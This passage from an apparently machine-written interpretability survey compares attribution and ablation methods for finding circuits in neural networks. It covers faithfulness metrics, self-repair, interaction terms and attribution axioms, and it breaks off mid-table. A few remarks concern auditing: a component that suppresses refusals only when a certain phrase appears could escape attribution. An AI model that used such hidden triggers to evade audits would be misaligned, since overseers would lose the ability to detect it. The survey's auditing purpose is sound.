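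faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

The benchmark calculates faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR rewards finding components that help the model do the task, while CMD rewards matching the model's actual behaviour, including the effects of components that work against the task.

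The four-component network from the first section shows how much the two measures can differ. Its contributions are A +3.0, B −3.0, C +2.5 and D −0.5, and its full score is 2.0. The table shows circuits built by adding components in order of signed score, then circuits built in order of absolute score.

| Size | By signed score | Faithfulness | By absolute score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
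| 1 | A | 1.50 | A | 1.50 |
| 2 | A, C | 2.75 | A, B | 0.00 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 2.50 | A, B, C | 1.25 |
| 4 | all | 1.00 | all | 1.00 |

If we average over the four sizes instead of computing the area, the signed order has a CPR of 1.94 and the absolute order 0.94. The signed order scores better because it leaves B out until the end. On CMD, where lower is better, the absolute order scores better, with 0.44 against 0.94. CMD is also imperfect. At size 2, adding B moves the circuit further from the full model, even though B is one of the model's two most influential components.

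Results on real models show a similar split. Edin and colleagues ran GIM on the benchmark's four tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It averaged 2.13 on CPR, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method that could run on every task, and the two methods scored about the same on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive components from negative ones. That would help only with CPR, because for CMD they ranked components by absolute score, as Mueller and colleagues had done. However, a method with a high CPR can still score individual components inaccurately. Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on attention heads in 12 of 13 tasks.

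Measuring each connection's effect exactly is not enough either. On the name task in GPT-2 small, patching connections one at a time gave a CMD of 0.02, close to perfect. On the same task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, this method gave 0.49, worse than the 0.15 from attribution patching, which only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they used too few examples for the exact method, which is slower. They also note that the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

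Later work has continued to use both measures, though not always together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a circuit-finding competition, suggests that CMD may suit researchers who want to explain everything a model does to produce a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD for RelP, another modified gradient method, on Llama 3.1. An auditor usually needs what CMD measures. If the score tracks an unwanted answer, the components with negative contributions suppress that answer. If the score tracks the correct answer, a component that undermines the model has a negative contribution, so a list of the highest scores will leave it out.

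### Direct attribution and later erasure

Direct attribution measures a component's direct effect, which is how far its output points in the direction that raises the score. It needs no patching, and the contributions add up to the score, but it doesn't account for how later layers respond to the component's output.

Suppose a head in layer 1 adds 4.0 to the score, and an MLP in layer 3 reads the head's output and removes it by writing −4.0. Direct attribution gives the head +4.0 and the MLP −4.0. But ablating the head doesn't change the final score, because the MLP then has nothing to remove. Direct attribution therefore overstates the head's net effect on the score, which is zero.

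Erasure can also hide a component's function. If a layer-2 component used the head's output before the MLP removed it, the head matters because of that use, which its direct score leaves out. The MLP would appear to counteract the head when it might only be clearing space in the residual stream. Edin and colleagues list erasure by MLP neurons, along with backup components, among the known reasons why ablating a component can have surprisingly little effect.

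Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared direct attribution with activation patching in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A reward model gives a response a single score for quality, and developers use these scores to train language models. Each of the two models has 32 layers, which makes 64 components, counting each attention layer and each MLP as one. For each model, Nadaf took one pair of responses for helpfulness, one for correctness and one for safety, and ranked the components twice, once by the size of their direct attribution and once by the size of their patching effect.

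Direct attribution and patching ranked the components differently. In Skywork, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.45 for helpfulness, −0.26 for correctness and −0.07 for safety. In ArmoRM, it was −0.28, +0.13 and +0.08, respectively. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest direct attributions, with the final MLP highest at 5.60, but their patching effects were close to zero. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31, but its direct attribution was unremarkable.

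Nadaf explains the small patching effects of late MLPs by redundancy, with parallel routes compensating for what the patch removes. Redundancy can't explain the final MLP's small effect, because no later component can respond to the patch. Direct attribution and patching may give different results for the final MLP because they use different baselines. Direct attribution measures a contribution from zero, while patching compares one response with another. If the final MLP adds about the same amount to both responses, it can have a large direct attribution and almost no patching effect.

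The patching results also call for caution. An effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward gap between the two responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Swapping the first MLP's activations probably disrupted the whole computation as well as changing which response it represented. Because each correlation comes from only one pair of responses, the study is good evidence that the two methods can disagree badly, but weak evidence about how often they do or which one to trust. An analyst who runs both methods can treat a large gap between their results as a reason to investigate.

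### Inhibitors that are silent on the tested input

Some components matter because of what they would do on another input. If an inhibitor is inactive both on the tested input and at the baseline, its activation does not change between the two. Multiplying that change by the gradient gives a contribution of exactly zero, even if the gradient is improved.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image classifiers. In the paper's terms, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a source of positive input and a negative connection from whatever detects the concept. For example, a neuron that supports "Irish setter" might respond to a setter's features and be inhibited by another breed's snout. A photograph of a setter doesn't contain that snout, so attribution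 highlights only the setter's features.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to report whether an image contains a green pixel. The green detector had a negative connection to the "no green pixel" output. On images without green, Integrated Gradients highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which were irrelevant to the right answer. On an image that did contain a green pixel, that pixel received a negative attribution for the same output.

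To fix this, they explain each class on images from other classes as well as its own. They also search for the image patches that lower a neuron's activation the most. To test whether ordinary classifiers rely on absences, they took the 100 images that most activated each neuron or channel in a late layer and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In the classifier VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with the most inhibiting patch. Two other classifiers showed the same pattern, though the drop was much smaller in one of them.

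An experiment on skin lesions shows how overlooking an inhibitor can leave a fault in place. In a widely used dataset, photographs of benign lesions often include a colourful patch, and a classifier can learn to rely on it. Hesse and colleagues created a version of the dataset in which every benign training image had a patch. They then applied a standard fix, which trains the model to give the patch little attribution when it predicts "benign". The repaired model averaged 77 per cent accuracy on images without patches, but when they added patches to the malignant images, it classified only 17 per cent of those correctly. The model no longer used the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, but it still used the patch's absence as evidence that a lesion was malignant.

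Also penalising the patch's attribution to the "malignant" output raised the share of malignant lesions the model detected when a patch was present from 17 to 43 per cent. Accuracy on images without patches rose to 81 per cent, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data. The model still missed more than half of these lesions, so it kept some of the bias, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that they removed it.

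This is closer to an example of attribution hiding a harmful mechanism than any of the language-model studies in the previous section. However, the researchers built the bias in deliberately, and testing with the patches moved was enough to expose it.

Hesse and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models but tested it only on images, where it is easier to use. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so an analyst can explain each class on examples of all the others. Text has no such list. If a component suppresses refusals only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, it will score zero on every prompt without that phrase. An auditor could search a large body of text for passages that make the model less likely to refuse, but would find the component only if the phrase, or something close to it, appeared there.

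## What if one component's effect depends on another's state?

A component's contribution often depends on the state of other components. An attention head may matter only while another head is working, or only after another has failed. Such interactions can make an important component seem to have no effect, even when nothing cancels its contribution.

### Cancellation and redundancy

Two tiny networks each have two parts, a and b, that both equal 1. One network outputs a − b, and the other outputs max(a, b), the larger of the two. Removing a part means setting it to 0.

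| Network | Intact | Without a | Without b | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the subtraction, the parts cancel. Removing either one changes the output by 1, but removing both changes nothing. In the maximum, the parts are redundant because either is enough by itself. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both takes the output to 0. Ablating one part at a time therefore reveals parts that cancel but misses redundant ones, while ablating both together does the reverse.

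Only the redundant network has an interaction. In the subtraction, the separate changes of −1 and +1 add up to the joint change of zero. In the maximum, both separate changes are zero but the joint change is −1, so the effect belongs only to the pair.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundant components to an OR gate, such as max(a, b), where a and b are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Restoring either component in the corrupted run (denoising) brings the output back to 1, but corrupting only one in the clean run (noising) changes nothing, so denoising finds both components and noising finds neither. In an AND gate, such as min(a, b), noising either component breaks the output, but denoising only one has no effect. Patching in only one direction will miss one of these arrangements.

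### Why models recover from ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how each later layer's direct effect changed. When they ablated an attention layer this way, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

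A toy model shows the difference between the two responses. Let the output be x + f, where x normally equals some input u. Under erasure, f is always −x, so the output is always 0. Under self-repair, f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing, so the output is always u. Ablating x doesn't change the output in either case, even though erasure is cancellation and self-repair is redundancy.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But dropout isn't necessary, because the Chinchilla model developed backup behaviour without it.

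Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete and erratic. When the same head was ablated, the rest of the model restored almost none of its direct effect on some tokens and more than the full effect on others.

Some of this recovery comes from normalisation rather than from any component. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They also found neurons in later MLPs that partly erase a head's output, and erase less once the head is removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one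 head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for this effect on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer reduces whatever error remains in the current prediction. A head that can copy names would then do so only if no earlier head had. Backup heads started copying names when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which is consistent with this idea. But later components don't seem to make up for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, so the idea explains only part of models' behaviour.

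Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that copy the right name in the name task and measured how much each of three sources of repair contributed to the recovery. In GPT-2 XL, with ten heads ablated, copy-suppression heads like L10H7 restored 0.32 logits by suppressing less, all other components restored a net 0.51, and rescaling restored the remaining 0.14.

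Repair was much weaker in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, Pythia-410M recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it lost, while Pythia-12B recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that the small model had more suppression that could weaken after the removal. Its suppression heads reduced the right answer's lead by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final logit difference, compared with 0.2 logits, or 5 per cent, in the large model. The study covers only one task, but if the pattern holds for others, ablating one component at a time is more trustworthy in large models.

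Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage at all. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, they weakened it in steps and measured what later parts of the model contributed at each step:

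contribution = constant + slope × strength of the signal

The strength is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Of the 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope when their contribution was plotted against signal strength, and straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of the range. For 52 of the 68, the slope was negative, so their contribution grew steadily as the signal weakened. A component that switches on only after a failure would show no change and then a sudden rise. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases opposition that was already present.

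The evidence for a steady response is good, at least on this task. But a negative slope doesn't prove that a component opposed the answer in the intact model. For example, a component with a constant of 0.5 and a slope of −0.3 contributes +0.2 while the signal is intact and +0.5 once it is gone, so it contributes positively in both cases.

### Four runs for one component

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general way to measure how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. It needs four runs, one for each combination of inputs:

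| Run | Input to the model | Component's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean |
| Noised | clean | corrupted |
| Denoised | corrupted | clean |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted |

The scores from these runs give three quantities:

- NIE = clean − noised
- PIE = denoised − corrupted
- INT = NIE − PIE = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

NIE stands for natural indirect effect, PIE for pure indirect effect and INT for interaction. The names come from causal mediation analysis, where the "indirect" effect of changing the prompt is the part that passes through the component. Each therefore includes the component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers.

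NIE measures what the model loses when only this component is corrupted, and PIE measures what it gains when only this component is clean. For part a of the maximum, NIE is 0 and PIE is 1, so INT is −1. For part a of the minimum, NIE is 1 and PIE is 0, so INT is +1. A negative INT means the component matters less when the rest of the model has the clean input, and a positive INT means it matters more.

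Components normally interact through the residual stream. Each component adds its output to a stream that already carries information from earlier layers, and other heads in the same layer add theirs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything that goes around the component its bypass. Patching changes the component's output but leaves the bypass as it was on the original input. Later layers receive only the sum of the two and respond to it nonlinearly, so the effect of the patch depends on the bypass.

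Suppose that the later layers just square the sum, and that the component and its bypass are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean run gives (1 + 1)² = 4, the noised and denoised runs each give 1, and the corrupted run gives 0. NIE is 3, PIE is 1 and INT is 2. Expanding the square shows where the 2 comes from: it is the cross term, 2 × component × bypass, which neither could produce alone. For a real network, the general form is

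INT = change in component × average curvature × change in bypass

The changes are vectors, and the curvature is a matrix averaged over the stream's values between the four runs. INT is therefore zero if the component or the bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of changing them add, as they do when the later layers respond linearly.

These conditions often hold in artificial test models. Researchers sometimes evaluate attribution methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because they know exactly how those transformers work. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component. A method could therefore do well on those models and still fail on a trained one.

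### Heads that each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the four runs to every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts from the name task. Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The table shows the average effect on the logit difference for seven heads, with their ranks among all 144.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
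|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | helps detect repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | helps detect repeated name | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
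| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Putting L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head does. Corrupting L9H9 in a clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss. If PIE and INT are treated as two contributions, their cancellation ratio is 16.5. For L9H6, the interaction is large enough to reverse the sign, so an analyst who used only noising would conclude that this name mover harms the task.

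Ranking by NIE also underrates backup heads. The four that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

Ranking by PIE misses most of a different group, nine heads early in the circuit that help detect the repeated name and pass on its position. All nine are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE. In a corrupted run, their clean output has almost no effect because the heads that would use it are working from different names. Removing the interaction from NIE doesn't correct the ranking, because it discards nearly everything these heads contribute.

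The agreement between the two rankings depends on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task in which the two prompts differ by one word, singular in one and plural in the other. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. The correlation was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year. It was lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the years task in GPT-2 XL.

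Choosing very similar prompts would therefore make the rankings agree, but it can hide heads that belong to the circuit. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, a name is still repeated, so patching barely affects the heads that detect repetition. All four of the circuit's induction heads, including L5H5, then fall outside the top 26 in the NIE ranking.

### Removing heads in groups

Scores for single heads, even with INT included, don't predict the effect of removing several heads together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's heads into the 26 in the name circuit and the 118 outside it, then patched each group with activations from the corrupted prompts.

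| Heads removed | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the groups acted independently, removing all 144 heads would lower the score by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual fall is smaller than the fall from removing the circuit alone, and this was true of 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The heads outside the circuit raise the score by 1.44 while the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 once the circuit is removed. Because their effect changes sign with the state of the circuit, neither figure is their "true" contribution.

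Removing smaller groups of heads shows why INT can't reliably identify backups. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have a negative INT but about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. L11H2 goes from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. INT compares a component with the rest of the model as a whole, so it can't show which other component its effect depends on.

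Components overlap in a similar way on the years task. Removing one early MLP from GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374 and removing the next lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate drops.

### One score or several?

Having one score per component lets an analyst rank thousands of components and focus limited resources on the highest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that interaction complicates this, but argue that researchers should report INT as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. A large INT suggests that a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components. Energy economists faced a similar choice over the residual in early Laspeyres decompositions.

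The case for reporting INT is strong, partly because it takes little extra compute. All components share the clean and corrupted runs, so an analyst who already has NIE needs only one more patched run per component to get PIE and INT. When a question calls for a single score, NIE is the right one for measuring what disabling a component would do on the tested prompts, and PIE is the right one for measuring what that component could do by itself in the corrupted context. An auditor looking for parts that could produce an unwanted answer needs both, because L9H9 would look minor under NIE and L8H6 would look irrelevant under PIE.

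However, INT is better as a warning than as an explanation. The negative name movers and the heads that detect repetition all have a positive INT, but they depend on the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. Without an S-inhibition head, a detector has less effect on the output because part of its route is gone. A negative name mover also has less effect, but its effect was harmful to begin with. The sign of INT alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A small INT doesn't prove independence either, as L10H2 shows.

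### The cost of checking combinations

Measuring every interaction would require testing every combination of components. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three in GPT-2 small is manageable because the model is small. But its 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of all sizes, and even the 26 heads of the name circuit form 67 million. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already had a reason to remove the three name movers together.

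A search needs less compute if it starts from components the analyst already knows about. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure every other head's ablation effect with those components present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. The compute needed rises in proportion to the number of heads. The second measurement is essential because, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a head that never does anything.

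Gong and colleagues tested the method by removing the three name movers and looking for the eight known backups. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. For AtP\* with GradDrop, the best score based only on the intact model, the figure was 67 per cent. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method's figure fell to 40 per cent, so it was responding to which heads were missing and not just to the amount of damage. With the name movers removed, preventing the eight top-ranked heads from changing their outputs caused a further drop of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

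Results beyond this circuit were weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires a correct starting set, so it can find what takes over from a mechanism an auditor has identified but offers little help when the auditor has missed the mechanism.

Most of the detailed evidence on interaction comes from the same name circuit, which is unusually well suited to studying it. The circuit's heads fall into groups with distinct roles, which researchers had identified before anyone calculated INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could therefore check that INT matched known roles, but they could not show that it would reveal unknown ones. They warn that INT would be harder to interpret in a model whose functions are spread across many components. Even in this circuit,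 PIE's standard deviation across prompts was larger than the size of its average for 22 of the 26 heads.

Evidence is mixed on whether single ablations become more reliable in larger models. Gupta and colleagues found that self-repair shrinks as Pythia models grow, which suggests that they should. Yet the rankings by NIE and PIE agreed less in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small on the same task. Both results can be true because heads also interact when they depend on one another, and a larger model could have fewer backups but more of these dependencies.

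## What do the axioms of attribution guarantee about offsetting contributions?

When components interact, part of their joint effect belongs to no single component, and a method that gives each component one score has to divide that part among them. Many researchers justify how they divide it with axioms, conditions they think any sensible set of scores should meet. But a method can satisfy all the usual axioms and still give a score of zero to a component that matters.

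### Five axioms

Suppose a network has a set N of n components. Let v(S) be the output score when the components in a set S have their actual activations and all the others are at baseline. Then v(∅) is the baseline score and v(N) is the network's actual score. An attribution method gives component j the contribution φⱼ.

| Axiom | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Contributions sum to the whole change | φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅) |
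| Null player | A component that never changes the score gets zero | If v(S ∪ j) = v(S) for every S, then φⱼ = 0 |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable components get equal contributions | If v(S ∪ i) = v(S ∪ j) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
| Linearity | Contributions to a sum of outputs are the sums of the separate contributions | φⱼ(v + λw) = φⱼ(v) + λφⱼ(w) |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output on every input get the same contributions | If f(x) = g(x) for every x, then φ(f) = φ(g) |

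Game theorists call completeness "efficiency" when it applies to Shapley values. Implementation invariance is a more suitable requirement for attributions to a network's inputs than for attributions to its internal components, because two networks with identical outputs can have entirely different components.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the contributions. Contributions of (2, 0) and (102, −100) both sum to 2, although the gross contribution is 2 in the first case and 202 in the second. The other axioms determine which is correct from the scores when only some components are active. If the second component never changes the score, the null player axiom gives it zero and completeness gives the first component 2. If the first always adds 102 and the second always subtracts 100, then (102, −100) is correct.

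The axioms can also require a method to hide an offset. A component whose direct and indirect effects are always +5 and −5 never changes the output, so the null-player axiom requires its score to be zero.

### What singles out Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies completeness, null player, symmetry and linearity together. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, set out the formula, which is equivalent to

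φⱼ = sum over every S without j of [s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ j) − v(S)]

where s is the number of components in S. The last bracket is what j adds to the components already present, and the weights average this over all the orders in which components can be added. For the redundant pair max(a, b) in the previous section, whichever component comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

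Integrated Gradients also uses the points between baseline and input. With input x, baseline x′ and output f, the score is

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the straight line from x′ to x

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They drew on cost-sharing theory, which studies how the users of a shared service should split its cost. Economists already knew the formula as the Aumann–Shapley method. In 1999, Friedman and Moulin showed that it is the only method that satisfies linearity, null player and two further conditions: changing the units of an input must not change its share, and when the cost depends only on total demand, each user must pay in proportion to their demand.

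Cost-sharing theorists had assumed that using more of a service never lowers its total cost. This rules out cancellation, so they could require every share to be zero or positive. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn pointed out in 2022 that increasing an input to a neural network can lower its output, so the claims that Integrated Gradients is unique don't carry over directly from cost sharing. They restored the claims by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no contribution may be negative if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input.

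Without this axiom, a method could assign offsetting scores to inputs that don't offset each other. Suppose the output is a × b² and both inputs go from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b. Another method could start from those scores, add 100 to a's score and subtract 100 from b's for every ab² term in the output, and do the reverse for every a²b term. It would still satisfy all five axioms in the table for polynomial outputs of two inputs. It would assign about +100.3 to a and about −99.3 to b, even though neither input ever lowers the output.

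### A zero score does not prove irrelevance

The null player axiom guarantees that an irrelevant component scores zero, but a component that scores zero may still be relevant. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two components, A and B, is active, and 0 otherwise. Adding A before B raises the output by 1, and adding A after B lowers it by 1. A's effect averaged over the two orders is therefore zero, and so is B's. But when both components are active, removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

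Raskutti and colleagues study causal Shapley values, where v(S) is the expected output after an experimenter sets the inputs in S. They argue that a zero score proves an input is irrelevant only under an extra assumption that rules out cancellation between its contributions, and they know of no general assumption of this kind in the literature. They do not claim that cancellation is common in practice, and they know of no study that establishes how often it happens.

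A nonzero Shapley value can also mislead. In another of their examples, one variable influences a second, the second influences a third, and the third influences the outcome. Once a model has the third variable, the first adds nothing to its predictions. The first still gets a nonzero Shapley value because it improves predictions when the third is missing.

### Gradients that change sign along the path

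Integrated Gradients can give a feature a misleading score of zero when the gradient changes sign between the baseline and the input. Suppose the output is 4x(1 − x), and x goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The gradient is positive over the first half of the path, which contributes +1, and negative over the second half, which contributes −1. The total score for x is therefore zero, even though the output reached 1 halfway along the path.

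Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a variant called ERIG that ignores the sign of each input's gradient. At every step along the path, it measures how much the output changed and divides that change among the inputs using these weights:

weight of input i = exp(gᵢ² ÷ τ) ÷ sum over all inputs j of exp(gⱼ² ÷ τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for input i, and a larger τ spreads the weights more evenly. The weights sum to 1, so completeness holds. But no weight is zero, so an input that has no effect on the output can still get some of the attribution, which violates the null player axiom.

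ERIG is a poor choice for finding inputs that offset each other. For the output 3a − b, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives a a score of +3 and b a score of −1. With τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues use, ERIG gives +1.87 and +0.13, so b gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. The output a − b stays at zero along the whole path, and ERIG gives both inputs zero.

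In return, ERIG is much more stable. On six image classifiers, small random changes to an image moved its scores 1,600 to 16,000 times less than those of Integrated Gradients. This is partly because ERIG's scores are smaller. On a measure that adjusts for their size, ERIG was 4 to 84 times more stable.

Myana and colleagues also tested a version that restores each gradient's sign. Its scores overlapped more with the labelled object in the image, averaging 0.18 to 0.25 depending on the classifier, compared with 0.11 to 0.16 for ERIG. However, it was less stable on all six classifiers. It also did worse on a test that reveals pixels in order of score and measures how quickly the classifier becomes confident.

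Myana and colleagues argue that gradients for background pixels change sign more often, so the signed contributions cancel. The cancellation makes the object stand out, but it also removes pixels that the classifier responds to. These results concern pixels, and the study did not test attention heads or other internal components.

### Rules that keep positive and negative terms apart

Some older methods tried to prevent cancellation at each neuron. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* introduced DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. The paper illustrates the problem with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

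min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

A network can compute the smaller of two inputs, a and b, as a − ReLU(a − b), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let a = 3 and b = 2, with a baseline of zero for both. The ReLU unit receives +3 from a and −2 from b, so it outputs 1. DeepLIFT's standard rule, Rescale, divides that output in proportion to the two terms, giving +3 to a and −2 to b. The network subtracts the unit's output from a, so a's total contribution is 3 − 3 = 0 and b's is 0 − (−2) = 2. Rescale therefore gives all the credit to b, although the network had to compare both inputs.

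The RevealCancel rule instead measures the effect of the positive terms with the negative terms absent and again with them present, and takes the average. It then does the same for the negative terms:

- positive effect = ½ × [ReLU(3) − ReLU(0)] + ½ × [ReLU(1) − ReLU(−2)] = 2
- negative effect = ½ × [ReLU(−2) − ReLU(0)] + ½ × [ReLU(1) − ReLU(3)] = −1

Now a gets 3 − 2 = 1 and b gets 0 − (−1) = 1, the same as their Shapley values. With more inputs, the rule only approximates Shapley values. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), the rule splits interactions evenly between the positive and negative groups, then uses the Rescale rule to divide each group's share.

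*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compares RevealCancel to the alpha-beta rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from 2015 that passes a score backwards one layer at a time. For each unit, the alpha-beta rule gives

contribution = (α × share of the positive terms − β × share of the negative terms) × unit's score

with α − β = 1. In the example, α = 1 and β = 0 give the ReLU unit's inputs +1 and 0, while α = 2 and β = 1 give them +2 and −1. The net contribution is always 1, but the analyst's choice of α decides the gross contribution. For a unit with a score of 2, setting α to 51 would produce the +102 and −100 from the start of this section.

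Both rules are now mainly of historical interest. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers have not extended RevealCancel to transformers. Newer methods include AttnLRP, which has its own rules for attention, and LibraGrad, which rebalances a transformer's gradients. Like GIM and RelP, these methods give each part a single signed score.

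Dejl and colleagues propose CAFE, a method that gives each input a positive score and a negative score. They illustrate the need for it with a neuron that estimates heart attack risk. Chest pain contributes +0.9, and pain that worsens with breathing contributes −1. The sum is negative, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero. The table shows how several methods score the two symptoms, both in this case and when chest pain contributes +1.1 instead. It combines CAFE's two scores into one per symptom.

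| Method | Chest pain +0.9, output 0 | Chest pain +1.1, output 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 and 0 | +1.1 and −1.0 |
| Shapley value or RevealCancel | +0.45 and −0.45 | +0.6 and −0.5 |
| CAFE at full sensitivity | +0.9 and −0.9 | +1.1 and −1.0 |

Every pair of attributions sums to the neuron's output, so completeness can't tell them apart. Integrated Gradients shows none of the conflict when the output is zero and all of it when the output is nonzero, because it satisfies the proportionality condition from cost sharing. The neuron's output depends only on the sum of its terms, so the method divides the output among the terms in proportion to their values, and each term gets zero when the output is zero.

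CAFE satisfies completeness and linearity, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the cancelled effect it reports. On real data, the middle setting usually worked best. CAFE predicted how changes to the inputs would affect simple networks with 14 per cent less error than Integrated Gradients on a home-loan dataset, but with almost the same error on two others.

Dejl and colleagues also estimate that 49 per cent of neurons in their simple networks, and 30 per cent in their small transformers, take part in conflicts of this kind. These estimates are rough because the method counts neurons that were inactive despite having non-zero inputs. That includes neurons whose inputs were all negative, and therefore not in conflict, and leaves out conflicts in active neurons.

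### A test with known conflicts

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on small hand-built networks, each with one known behaviour. In their "conflicting features" test, each of ten ordinary inputs has a partner that can cancel its effect. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows the mean squared error of four methods' scores.

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
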